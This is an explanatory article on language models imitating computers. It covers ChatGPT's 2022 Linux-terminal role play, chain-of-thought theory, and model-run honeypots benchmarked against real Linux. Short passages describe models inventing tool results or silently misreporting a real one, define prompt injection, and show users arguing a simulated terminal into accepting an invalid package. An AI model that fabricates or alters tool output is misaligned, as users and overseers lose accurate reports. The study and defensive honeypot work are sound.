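# Can language models run simulated computers, and do natural-language prompts act as programs?

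## What it means for a language model to run a program

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Since 2022, people have used these models to imitate computers by asking one to act as a Linux terminal, typing commands, and reading replies that look like a machine's. Others write procedures in plain English for a model to carry out. They consider the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it starts to write, to be a program. Whether they are right depends on what "running a program" means, and the phrase has several meanings.

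### Tokens, prompts and the context window

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Model families split numbers into tokens differently. Newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). The number 391 is therefore one token in those Llama and GPT models and three in Qwen models.

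Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. This loop is autoregressive decoding. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, define the simplest version, which always takes the most probable token:

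x_{n+1} = the token u that maximises p(u | x_1, …, x_n)

The same formula gives the next token, x_{n+2}, with x_{n+1} added to the inputs. Many products instead draw each token at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs.

In a chat product, the sequence usually opens with a system prompt, the part of the prompt written by whoever deploys the model. The user's messages, the model's replies and any documents follow. All of it has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, calls the window a "working memory" and gives its size as a million tokens for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. In early 2024, the largest models in wide use had windows of 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to the computer scientist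 Erik Meijer in *Virtual Machinations*. But accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, which Anthropic calls context rot.

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation. The model carries information from one token to the next only through the text in the window.

### Why a longer computation needs more text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. The design fixes the number of layers, so a longer prompt requires more arithmetic in total but does not add layers. The maximum number of operations the model can perform in sequence, each using the result of the last, is therefore the same for easy and hard tokens.

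Some problems seem to need a longer chain. For example, the natural way to find the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps is to make the swaps one at a time and track where each cup is. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰ if it answers immediately. These are the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The cup problem in its general form is outside this class.

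A transformer can compute more if it writes intermediate steps before its answer. Writing T tokens first raises the number of serial steps available to T, and a transformer whose internal vectors grow only with the logarithm of the input length can then compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each written token is fed back in as input, so the next pass can start from where the last one finished. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a 2023 paper on the same question, describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". In both papers, a chain of steps adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a good deal if it grows in proportion to the input.

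Li and colleagues also trained transformers on three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial: composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring, and evaluating a logic circuit. The models needed only a small number of layers to succeed when they wrote out intermediate steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

These theorems are about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. For example, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model that had learned multi-digit multiplication through a special training procedure, and found that it had learned to connect the right digits across long distances. Standard training does not push a transformer towards those connections. The limit on work per token also does not apply to every design. Looped transformers, covered in *A Formal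 Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, which gives them more serial steps without writing any tokens.

### What an ordinary computer does

An ordinary computer keeps its program in memory, along with the data the program works on. The processor holds the address of the next instruction. It fetches that instruction, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. The computer's state is what it must keep between steps, such as files, variables and the current directory. Each instruction changes the state by a fixed rule.

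The specification for RISC-V, an open processor design, shows how exact such a rule is. Its *"M" Extension for Integer Multiplication and Division* defines the instruction MUL, which multiplies the values in two registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and places the lower bits of the product in a named destination register. If one register holds 17 and the other holds 23, the destination will hold 391 until another instruction overwrites it. The specification also defines the result of division by zero, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, as a quotient with every bit set to 1.

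Most people meet these rules at a distance, through a shell, a program that reads typed commands and carries them out. Suppose someone types this into Bash, a common Linux shell:

`echo $((17*23))`

Bash evaluates the expression inside the double parentheses and substitutes the result, as described in *Arithmetic Expansion*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. The command becomes `echo 391`, which prints 391 on the screen. If the expression is invalid, as in `$((17*))`, Bash prints an error message and does not run `echo`.

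If someone types `x=17`, does other things for an hour, and then types `echo $((x*23))`, Bash still has 17 stored under `x`. A model imitating Bash has only the text in its context window, so `x=17` must still be there and the model must use it correctly. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text as the window fills, and Anthropic offers a feature that replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out `x=17`, the model no longer has the variable's value.

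### Three ways to print 391

Suppose someone types `echo $((17*23))` to a language model prompted to act as a Linux terminal. A competent model prints 391. It can produce this answer by recalling or guessing it, by writing out the multiplication, or by calling a real shell.

Recall takes the least computation. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could have memorized many of their products from its training text. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) notes that models do better at arithmetic on numbers that appear often in their training data, which one would expect if they were recalling answers rather than applying a general rule for multiplying. But an immediate answer may not be pure recall. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes that the last digit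 is 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generates an explanation based on the school method of carrying the one, which is a poor guide to what the network did.

To work out 17 × 23 in writing, a model multiplies 7 by 3 to get 21, writes 1 and carries 2. It then multiplies 1 by 3 and adds the carried 2 to get 5, so the first row is 51. The second row, 17 × 20, is 340 by the same method, and the two rows add up to 391. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that every step of school multiplication involves only two digits and a carry. The network can do each step in a single pass, and the text already written holds the intermediate results. Writing out the steps is hardly necessary for 17 × 23, but it matters a great deal for two twenty-digit numbers, because no training text could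 cover every such pair.

But a model can also write out working that has no effect on its answer. One way to test this is to interrupt the model halfway, change the 51 to 61, and let it continue. If the model computes the total from the lines above it, the total will now be 401. If it still writes 391, it got the answer some other way.

The remaining route is a tool call, in which the model writes a request for ordinary software outside it to do something and return the result. When the model writes a request to run the command, the surrounding software pauses the model, runs the command in a real shell, puts the result, 391, into the context window and lets the model continue writing. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* objects, correctly, that delegating multiplication does not teach the model the algorithm, but this may not matter to someone who only wants the answer.

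A language model can make up a tool's output instead of waiting for the tool to run. In an example from Meijer, a user asks about the weather in Palo Alto. The model writes a call to a weather tool, then continues and invents the reply: rainy and 40°F. The surrounding software discards the invented reply, calls the actual tool, and inserts the real result, sunny and 80°F. Without that software, the transcript would have looked just as convincing. The model can also misreport a real result. Meijer warns that if the tool returns 10,000°F, the model may silently report 100°F, which fits its training data better. His remedy, borrowed from processor design, is to have the model handle only the names of variables while the surrounding software keeps their values.

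A system simulates a computer when it produces the output the computer would produce, whether or not anything carries out the computer's steps. It executes a program when it carries out the program's steps so that each result follows from the one before. A model that recalls 391 has simulated the shell. A model that works out the product line by line, with each line depending on the last, has executed a multiplication, though not by the steps Bash would use. With a tool call, a real machine executes the program. The user sees 391 in all three cases, and many products show little or nothing of what came before it.

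### Three separate questions

The simplest test of a model that behaves like a computer is whether its output looks right. Anyone with a real machine can check by typing the same commands into both and comparing the results. The test is useful because a convincing imitation is enough for some purposes, but a model that correctly outputs 391 passes regardless of how it got the number.

It is harder to establish whether a model carried out a program's steps than whether its output is correct. Doing so requires testing it on problems too large or unusual to have been memorized, inspecting its intermediate states, or checking a log of tool calls. A model that works through a long multiplication but drops one carry near the end has done most of the computation and still prints the wrong number, while a lucky guess can produce the right number without any of the computation. Mathematical proofs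 that a prompted language model can be a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any algorithm given enough memory and time, concern what is possible in principle and do not show what a particular model did with a particular command.

Another question is whether a prompt controls a model's behaviour the way code controls a machine's. In Bash, the command and the current state determine the value of `$((17*23))`, whereas a prompt only makes some continuations more likely than others. Given the broken command `echo $((17*))`, a model acting as a terminal might print a plausible error message, supply a missing number without saying so, or drop the role and explain the mistake.

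Control also involves which text counts as an instruction. A processor executes the instruction at the address held in a register called the program counter. If a user runs `echo "delete everything"` in Bash, Bash prints the words. A language model has no program counter. It receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens, any of which can affect what it writes next. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

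What a model can do unaided differs from what a product built on it can do, because deployed models now usually run code in a real sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do limited damage. Anthropic's *code execution tool* lets Claude run Bash commands and create and edit files. According to Anthropic, when a developer turns the tool on, Claude first judges whether running code would help with the request. A later version also preserves the state of an interactive session between runs, as a shell does. Some products start the sandbox without anyone asking. For example, Claude's web search can use it to filter results before they reach the context window. If such a system correctly multiplies two twenty-digit numbers, that is good evidence that the system works, but it is evidence about the model's own arithmetic only if the tools were off.

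## The Linux terminal inside ChatGPT, December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022. On December 3, Jonas Degrave, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, published a blog post in which the chatbot convincingly imitated a Linux computer. Degrave credited the idea to Frederic Besse and called the result a virtual machine, which usually means a computer simulated by software on another computer.

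The prompt opens with "I want you to act as a Linux terminal", as Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica's *No Linux?* (2022). It tells the model to reply only with what the terminal would show, in a single code block, and to add no explanations or commands of its own. The user puts plain-English remarks in curly brackets. The first command is `pwd`, which prints the current directory.

ChatGPT answered that the current directory was the root, the top of the file system. Degrave looked in the home directory and created a file of jokes there, which ChatGPT read back correctly. He then ran a line of Python that multiplies a number by 5 and adds 3, and for 6 ChatGPT printed 33. It also printed the correct output for a short program that lists the first ten prime numbers. Degrave wrote a file for Docker, software that packages a program with everything it needs to run, and ChatGPT printed the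 package's greeting. When he checked for a GPU, a chip that trains and runs neural networks, ChatGPT reported none, although it was running on many of them.

The machine also seemed to be online. It could ping the BBC, and it listed 1.12.1 as the latest version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Degrave opened web pages in Lynx, a text-only browser, and then visited ChatGPT's own website, where he found a language model named Assistant. He sent it questions in a format programs use to exchange data and got a sensible explanation of artificial intelligence. Finally, he gave Assistant the original prompt, and it too began acting as a Linux terminal.

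ChatGPT had no shell or browser at the time. It wrote every reply, including the web pages, one token at a time. The file of jokes persisted between commands because, as Ars Technica explained, each new request included the whole conversation so far. Edwards thought the model had probably learned how Linux behaves from manuals, troubleshooting posts on forums and logs of real shell sessions.

### Fast primes and a version number from the future

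Degrave wrote playfully, but some of his conclusions are worth checking. The prime-number program took about 30 seconds on his laptop and about 10 seconds in ChatGPT, and he concluded that the virtual machine was already faster for some jobs.

He had chosen a very short and very inefficient program. *Python one liner* (2022), by the GitHub user T1T4N, is a program of this kind. It finds every prime below 3¹⁰, or 59,049, by trying to divide each number by the smaller ones, then keeps the first ten. That takes well over 100 million divisions. ChatGPT only had to write 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29, a list that appears on many web pages, and the ten seconds were how long OpenAI's busy servers took to write it.

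An optimizing compiler might also skip most of the work because only ten primes are needed, so a fast answer does not prove that the model recalled the list. But it isn't evidence that the code ran, either. Asking for the first ten primes above 48,000 would have been a better test, because the laptop would have needed about as long and ChatGPT could hardly have memorized the answer.

The PyTorch result is harder to explain, because version 1.12.1 came out on August 5, 2022, and OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of ChatGPT's training data. Degrave joked that the machine must be in an alternate universe. A live internet connection would not explain the result, because PyTorch 1.13 had come out in October and a machine online in December would have reported that version.

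Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) suggests, more simply, that the number dates from the summer because OpenAI trained the model then. This contradicts the September 2021 cutoff. It also fits poorly with Clarifai's *How does ChatGPT work*, which draws on OpenAI's announcement and says the underlying GPT-3.5 series model finished training in early 2022.

However, OpenAI trained the model further after that, using conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. A trainer working in August or later could have mentioned the current version of PyTorch. The dates fit, but there is no direct evidence of such a conversation.

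The version number 1.12.1 may also have been a lucky guess. A model that had seen PyTorch reach version 1.9 by September 2021 could easily produce it as a plausible later number, since there are not many plausible ones. A single session can't show whether the number was memorized or guessed. Running the command in twenty fresh sessions would have helped, because a memorized version should recur and a guess should vary.

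Degrave also thought that ChatGPT had recognized that a model like itself would be at its own web address, and had inferred that it should answer as itself. This is partly right, because the address contained the words "openai" and "chat", and ChatGPT had to connect them with its training to describe itself as a language model made by OpenAI. But there was no second chatbot for it to describe. The same network wrote both the terminal's output and Assistant's answers, and a question about artificial intelligence got ChatGPT's usual answer in a different format. The software developer Simon Willison gave a better description in his blog post *5th December 2022*, where he wrote that Degrave had got the model to "hallucinate" these responses.

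### Other people try it

Some readers doubted the session in Degrave's post. One wrote on a forum that it looked almost impossible without a real Linux machine behind it or heavy cherry-picking. Others tried the prompt and found that it worked, though less smoothly than in the post.

On December 5, Edwards repeated the experiment for Ars Technica. He installed imaginary software, connected to an imaginary text adventure and fought a troll, and ChatGPT tracked the hit points correctly. HackerNoon's *How to build a Python interpreter inside ChatGPT* adapts the prompt to Python, with `a=1` as the first command. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* reports that another user had ChatGPT simulate a dial-up bulletin board, where a fictional person called Lisa was waiting in the chatroom.

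One user's long session on December 4 is more useful than any of these because it includes the mistakes. The user took a small C program that prints "ho ho", changed every h to a g with the command `tr`, then saved, compiled and ran the result. ChatGPT printed "go go". The user later put two versions of the program in separate directories and moved one of them. The old location then gave an error, and the new one worked. ChatGPT is unlikely to have seen this sequence of commands in training, so it must have tracked the change of letter from the source code to the output.

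But the same session contains errors that no real computer would make:

| Task | ChatGPT's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Count the bytes in a file containing "hi there" | 10 | 9 |
| List the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain a 1 | 11, 17, 21 | 10 to 19, and 21 |
| Print 5 + 7 in base 5 | 32 | 22 |
| Run a loop that counts down from 6 to 3 and skips 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 3 |
| Sort the contents of four one-letter files, two of them listed twice | A, B, B, C, C, D | A, H, T, T, X, X |
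| Keep the first 15 bytes of a C program, add a new ending and run it | go veeeeely | veeeeely |

The loop starts with x at 6 and y at 1, prints x whenever y is not 0, and lowers both by one until x reaches 2. A person can trace it on paper in a minute, but its output, unlike a list of primes, does not appear on thousands of web pages. ChatGPT left out 6 instead of 5. It made the same mistake when the user started x at 7, leaving out the first number instead of the second.

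In the sorting task, files called a, b, c and d contained the letters A, X, T and H. ChatGPT sorted the letters correctly for two commands that listed each file once. The next command listed two of the files twice, and ChatGPT printed the file names in capitals instead of the contents. The correct letters were still in the conversation a few lines up, so the model failed to use state that was available to it.

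Some of the correct answers are also less impressive than they look. When asked for the 1926 calendar, ChatGPT got eight of the twelve months right. But 1926 has the same calendar as 2010 and 2021, so ChatGPT may have copied the correct months from a calendar for one of those years.

The simulated internet worked less well. Several users could not get it to connect, though one succeeded by looking up a site's IP address and connecting to that. When a user requested a page that did not exist, ChatGPT invented one with contents to match its name. Another user downloaded a nonexistent OpenAI code repository and browsed its files. A real server would have returned an error in both cases.

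Users could also change the simulated computer's output by arguing with ChatGPT. One tried to install googler, a real program for searching Google from the command line, and the installation failed. The user then told ChatGPT in curly brackets to treat the package as valid, and it began to produce search results. When another user objected that a website would never return the address ChatGPT had given, it produced a different address. The curly brackets were part of Degrave's design, but they let users do things that no command can do on a real computer, such as making a missing package available by declaring it valid.

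### Telling execution from plausible text

A useful test needs an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, such as the hash of a fresh random string. The hash function MD5 turns any text into 32 hexadecimal digits by mixing it through many small steps, each of which depends on the last. Changing one letter of the text changes about half the bits of the result, so training on a million hashes would teach a model what hashes look like but barely help it predict the hash of a new string.

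In December 2022, users asked ChatGPT to compute MD5 hashes, and it failed. For one short string it gave a hash that was mostly "5a" repeated and had an odd number of digits. A minute later it refused the same request, saying it could not perform cryptographic calculations. The failure shows that ChatGPT did not carry out MD5, but MD5 is a long computation to do without writing anything down, and the model may still have been able to carry out shorter ones, such as changing h to g.

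Another user tried base64, a reversible code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The user encoded a unique message with deliberate typos, which ChatGPT could not have memorized. ChatGPT decoded the message but tried to correct the typos. A real decoder would have left them in, because it applies a fixed rule regardless of what the message means.

Files can also test the model's memory. If a user saves a random string, runs fifty other commands and reads the file again, a correct answer shows that the model can find and copy text from far back in its context window. To test execution as well, the user can change the file several times along the way, swapping letters, deleting a line and joining it to another file, so that the final contents appear nowhere in the conversation until the model prints them. Researchers have since measured how closely simulated shells match real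 ones, and how well models trace code.

All these tests assume that the model has no access to a real computer, but ChatGPT later gained access to one. In *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, a blog post from June 2024, the writer asked ChatGPT to list the files on its machine and found the source code of the web app that connected it to IPython, an interactive version of Python. One file, at 28,197 bytes, was too long to print in one reply, so the writer requested it in pieces and joined them. The session looks much like one from 2022, but real software was running the commands.

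### Simulators and role play

In September 2022, three months before Degrave's post, an essay called "Simulators", published under the pseudonym janus, offered a way to understand such results. janus argued that a network trained only to predict text learns the patterns of whatever produced the text and, given the start of a document, continues it as that process would have. In janus's view, such a network is not well described as an agent with goals, an oracle that answers questions, or a tool, which is how writers on AI safety had usually imagined advanced AI.

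janus distinguished the simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the trained network, a fixed rule for getting from the text so far to the next token. The simulacra are the people and things that appear in the text, and they change with the prompt. janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens without being any of the things they govern. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether ChatGPT is a Linux terminal or a helpful assistant, since the same network can produce both.

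The theory accounts well for the sessions of December 2022. Degrave's prompt followed by `pwd` looks like the start of a shell log, where the next line is a directory. After a command to read a file, a log usually shows whatever someone put in the file earlier. A log of a successful web request contains a web page, so ChatGPT wrote one whether or not the site existed. Most text is spelled correctly, which may be why the decoded message lost its typos.

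The theory is much less useful for predicting which answers will be right. Computing an MD5 hash takes a great deal of serial computation for a single answer, and a language model gains very little in training from attempting it. Learning that hashes are strings of random-looking digits is far easier. A model that simulated whatever process had produced its training text should still have learned to compute MD5, because the procedure is short, public and completely specified, and the internet is full of its outputs. ChatGPT instead simulated the terminal's output, and carried out the steps behind it only when they were few and easy.

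Beyond predicting text, ChatGPT had also learned to play one particular character, a polite assistant, from the trainers' conversations and the reinforcement learning that followed. It kept reverting to that character in the middle of convincing terminal sessions, apologizing and stating that language models cannot run commands.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot as an actor playing a part. People can then say that the character "knows" or "wants" something without attributing knowledge or desires to the network. The paper kept much of the simulator idea but added that the network maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation continues, rather than settling on one at the start.

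Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object without having chosen one, so if the user regenerates the final answer, a different object may appear that is equally consistent with all the earlier replies.

The home directory in Degrave's virtual machine had no definite contents until he listed it. If he had regenerated that reply, ChatGPT might have shown different files, and the output of every later command would have had to be consistent with those instead. A real computer already has its files stored on disk, so listing a directory twice gives the same result unless something has changed it.

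The actor metaphor works better when a model imitates a person than when it imitates a machine. An actor can play a mathematician without knowing any mathematics because the audience judges the performance, but if the actor plays a calculator, the audience can check the sums. Calling both outputs role play does not explain why ChatGPT got "go go" right and the countdown from 6 wrong.

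## Fake servers run by language models, compared with real Linux

A honeypot is a decoy computer that a defender puts on a network to attract intruders. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably hostile, and it records every command they type. Defenders study the recordings to learn about new methods of attack, and the decoy also diverts intruders from real machines. Honeypots date back to at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). Some are real computers, which are convincing but risky, because an intruder who takes one over can use it to attack others. Simulated ones are safer but easier to spot.

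Cowrie is a popular open-source honeypot that imitates a Linux machine. It has a fake file system, code that imitates common commands, and fixed replies for some others. For commands with no written reply, it prints "command not found". In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen commands on a standard installation. Cowrie did not recognize `journalctl`, which shows the system's logs, or `ss`, which lists network connections. When they asked for a compiler's version, it printed a raw template with `%s` in place of the version. Default replies also make honeypots easy to find. Bridges and colleagues describe a scan that used 20 signatures based on such replies to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet.

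A language model prompted to act as a terminal, like the one in Degrave's post, can write a plausible reply to almost any command. Because it only writes text, an intruder has no real shell to take over. A defender doesn't need the commands to run, as long as the intruder believes they did.

### From a single prompt to a stored record

McKee and Noever (2023), in *Chatbots in a Honeypot World*, proposed using language models as fake servers a month after Degrave's post. With the same prompt, they had ChatGPT imitate Linux, Windows and Mac terminals in ten demonstrations, including a network scan and a change to a file's time stamp. They did not systematically compare the results with real machines.

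Later in 2023, *LLM in the Shell* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2023) introduced shelLM, a working honeypot that connected GPT-3.5 to a login server and sent the model the whole session with each new command. shelLM also saved the transcript and reloaded it when the same intruder returned, so a file created one day could still be there the next. But when the transcript reached 16,000 tokens, shelLM deleted it, along with the intruder's files.

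Twelve people tested shelLM, knowing that it was a honeypot, and marked the outputs that gave it away. Linux experts judged 184 of GPT-3.5's 226 outputs realistic and the other 42, nearly one in five, wrong. The testers accepted 167 of the 184 realistic outputs and caught 41 of the 42 wrong ones. The paper's main result, a score of 0.90, is the share of realistic outputs that the testers accepted. The paper explains it as 90% of the answers seeming consistent with a Linux shell, which the counts do not support.

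Later tests with people gave no better results. Bridges and colleagues describe a study in which five graduate students graded more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 replies and found 52% of them convincing. The shelLM team then built a successor that covers more kinds of server and tested it on 89 human attackers. About 30% of those who got a model-run honeypot took it for a real system (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025, *VelLMes*). Most attacks on the open internet are automated, though, so a decoy can be useful without fooling an expert. In one three-week deployment described in the survey, effective attacks lasted an average of 5.83 commands in the best model-run honeypot and 2.96 in Cowrie.

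To keep better track of the simulated machine, *HoneyGPT* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) asks the model for three things after each command: the terminal's output, a note of what changed on the machine, and a score from 0 to 4 for how much the command mattered. If an intruder creates the directory `/tmp/a`, for example, the output is blank and the note records the new directory. Software includes all the notes so far in every later prompt. When the prompt gets too long, the software lowers the scores of older exchanges and removes the exchanges with the lowest scores, but keeps the notes. Because the model writes the notes itself, a mistaken note misleads it for the rest of the session.

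When the team replayed recorded attacks, more of them succeeded on HoneyGPT than on a real operating system. The team counted this as an advantage, since an intruder whose commands work is likely to stay longer. But it also makes HoneyGPT a less accurate imitation, because some attacks that worked on it failed on the real system.

In *LLMHoney*, Malhotra (2025) had an ordinary program keep the record instead. The program stores files and ready-made answers to common commands, and sends the model only unfamiliar commands, along with a description of the machine's current state. Malhotra reports that the model's replies stayed consistent with the stored files and users, but the main test used 138 separate commands and could not measure this consistency.

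Cowrie itself now has an experimental language-model option. It sends the model only the last ten commands as history, according to Cowrie's *Using the LLM Backend*, so the model can lose track of an earlier change of directory. The documentation warns that replies may not always match the state of the file system.

### ReconPotBench: three commands in a row

Most of these evaluations judged one output at a time, but an intruder can compare outputs. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,032 sessions of three commands that an intruder might use to explore an unfamiliar machine. In each session, the first command is about the network, the second about related software, and the third about hardware. The sessions are divided evenly into eight categories, including open ports, routing tables and DNS settings. The researchers wrote the first command of each session by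 hand, used GPT-5.4 to generate the other two, and reviewed the results. They then ran every command on a physical Linux computer to get reference outputs.

All the models received the same system prompt, with instructions to act as a realistic machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and to keep the machine's details the same throughout. For the second and third commands, the models also received the earlier commands and their own replies.

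GPT-5.4-mini judged the sessions with three kinds of score. Authenticity is a yes or no for each output, based on whether it matches the reference in meaning, type of information and general form. Consistency is a yes or no for the whole session, and a single contradiction about an address, process or network interface makes it a no. Utility is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the session would help an attacker.

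| System | Authenticity, first command | Authenticity, third command | Average authenticity | Consistency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 2.38 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.20 |

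GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average authenticity, but even they matched the real machine less than a third of the time. All ten closed models beat Cowrie on authenticity, but several open models did not. Cowrie was far more consistent than all 23 language-model configurations, whose consistency scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

### How a routing table contradicts itself

A routing table lists where a computer should send its network traffic. Suppose an intruder types `ip route` and the model replies with this line:

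`default via 192.168.1.1 dev eth0`

This means traffic for the outside world goes to the router at 192.168.1.1 through `eth0`, usually a wired connection. The intruder next asks for the firewall rules, and the model prints a rule for outgoing traffic on `wlan0`, usually a wireless connection. Finally, the intruder asks what network hardware is installed, and the model lists a single wireless card. Each reply could have come from a normal Linux machine, but together they describe a computer that sends its traffic through a wired port it doesn't have.

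A real computer is very unlikely to produce this session. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a record of each network interface, and its routes refer to those records. If someone removes an interface, the kernel removes the routes that use it. A language model has no such record. Its input includes the earlier line about `eth0`, but nothing forces the hardware list to match that line.

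Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in only 3% of the routing sessions and 1% of the sessions with ARP tables, which match network addresses to the hardware addresses of nearby devices. In the ARP sessions, 64% of its replies to the second command matched the reference, so individual replies were often correct even when the session was inconsistent. Sonnet did better when it had to link connections to the processes responsible for them (30%) or list open ports (18%). Wang and colleagues think explicit items such as port numbers are easier to maintain than relations that the text only implies.

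### Problems with the comparison

Some of the contradictions may come from the test, because the researchers fixed all three commands in advance. In the paper's worked example, the real machine has an interface called `wlan0`, and the later commands request its settings and driver. Suppose a similar session began with a command to list all interfaces, and the model invented one called `eth0`. A real intruder would then query `eth0`, but the test's next command would still query `wlan0`. If the model supplied settings for `wlan0`, the judge could mark the session inconsistent. If it replied that there was no such device, it would be consistent but would not match the reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a later command may refer to something chosen when they built the dataset, but they do not estimate how often this caused a failure.

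The authenticity scores have a similar problem. The prompt did not describe the reference computer, so the models had to guess what was on it. If that computer had no firewall rules, the right output might be blank, and a model that invented a sensible set of rules would fail. The prompt also included a request for valuable information, which encourages invention. An average of 0.30 is therefore a poor measure of a model's knowledge of Linux.

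Sonnet's authenticity may have fallen from 0.36 to 0.19 because the last command is always about hardware, which may be harder to guess, rather than because the model lost track as the session went on. Cowrie's authenticity also fell, from 0.21 to 0.15, even though its templates do not get worse with use. In the sessions on the state of network connections, Sonnet's authenticity rose from 0.26 to 0.35. A fair test of session length would put the same kinds of command in different orders.

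Cowrie's lead in consistency is also less impressive given its low utility score, which suggests that it often gave little information. A machine that prints "command not found" three times is still consistent. The most consistent language models, SecGPT-1.5B and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, may also have given little information, since they were the two smallest and rarely matched the real machine.

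To check the judge, two graduate researchers scored 416 sessions. They agreed with it on 91% of authenticity and utility scores and 97% of consistency scores. However, all of these sessions came from Sonnet 4.6, which was inconsistent about nine times in ten, so a judge that failed every session on consistency would also have agreed with the researchers most of the time. The check did not cover Cowrie, whose replies look quite different. Having the judge score the real computer's sessions for consistency would also have shown how high a score is achievable.

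The test left out the strongest models of late 2026, models trained specifically to simulate terminals, and systems that store the simulated machine's state outside the model. As the paper says, the scores therefore apply to somewhat older models with one shared prompt.

Still, the test probably doesn't account for all of the inconsistency. The sessions were only three commands long, and the models' input included their earlier replies, so lost text does not explain the contradictions. More capable models did not do much better. GPT-5.1 scored ten times as high on authenticity as Hunyuan-7B, a small open model, but 0.15 on consistency to Hunyuan's 0.12. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before it answers, had no clear benefit, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.13 on consistency with or without it. A model that reasons first still has to make up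 the details of a computer and keep them consistent.

### Storing the machine outside the model

In *HydraPoT*, Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues (2026) tested a separate record of the machine's state more directly. Their honeypot divides each session between a small local model, a larger cloud model and Cowrie, and sends the commands that change the machine most to the cloud model. An ordinary program records the current directory, files, installed software, users, security settings and services, and adds this record to every prompt.

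The team tested 29 pairs of commands in which the first changes something and the second depends on that change. One system handled the first command, a different system handled the second, and the result was compared with that of a real Ubuntu machine. When the two systems had no shared record, the second reply was right between 15% and 79% of the time, depending on which systems were paired. With the shared record, it was right every time.

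This is good evidence that a model can use an accurate record, at least over two commands. It is weaker evidence that a record works better than a transcript, because the second system apparently had little information without the record. The team also replayed 2,179 commands from 109 recorded attacks. HydraPoT's output was identical to the real machine's for 29% of them, compared with 31% when the cloud model handled everything and 25% for Cowrie. An exact match is a strict test, since times and process numbers vary even between real machines. But the record covers only some of what a Linux command can report, and the models still have to invent the rest.

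HydraPoT also updates its record from the replies, so a wrong reply can corrupt the record. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues recommend updating the record in software first, then having the model write output to fit it. Their early prototype relied on chat history and confused files with directories. In the newer version, Cowrie keeps the file system and answers the commands it knows, and the model answers the rest. This division and other measures cut calls to the model from ten per session to four.

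But the model's part of the work is harder. Gemma 4 26B passed about 97% of basic plausibility checks on its own but only 57% inside the honeypot, partly because it printed its reasoning in the terminal. Filters and fixed replies raised the pass rate to about 100% on a test of thirteen commands. The team has designed a separate, lasting record for each intruder but has not yet tested it. They also want to compare the honeypot with a decoy that keeps the same records without using a language model, because the decoy might do as well for less money.

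No record can make a command take effect outside the decoy. The shelLM paper presents convincing output from `wget`, a command that downloads files, as one of shelLM's strengths. But an intruder can ask the decoy to download a file from a server they control, then check that server's log. If the model only wrote the output, the log will contain no request.

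## Qwen-AgentWorld and other models trained to predict computer output

Several research groups train models specifically to imitate terminals and other computer systems, even though a real Linux terminal takes almost no resources to start and reports details such as its network card consistently. The groups mainly want these models for AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results.

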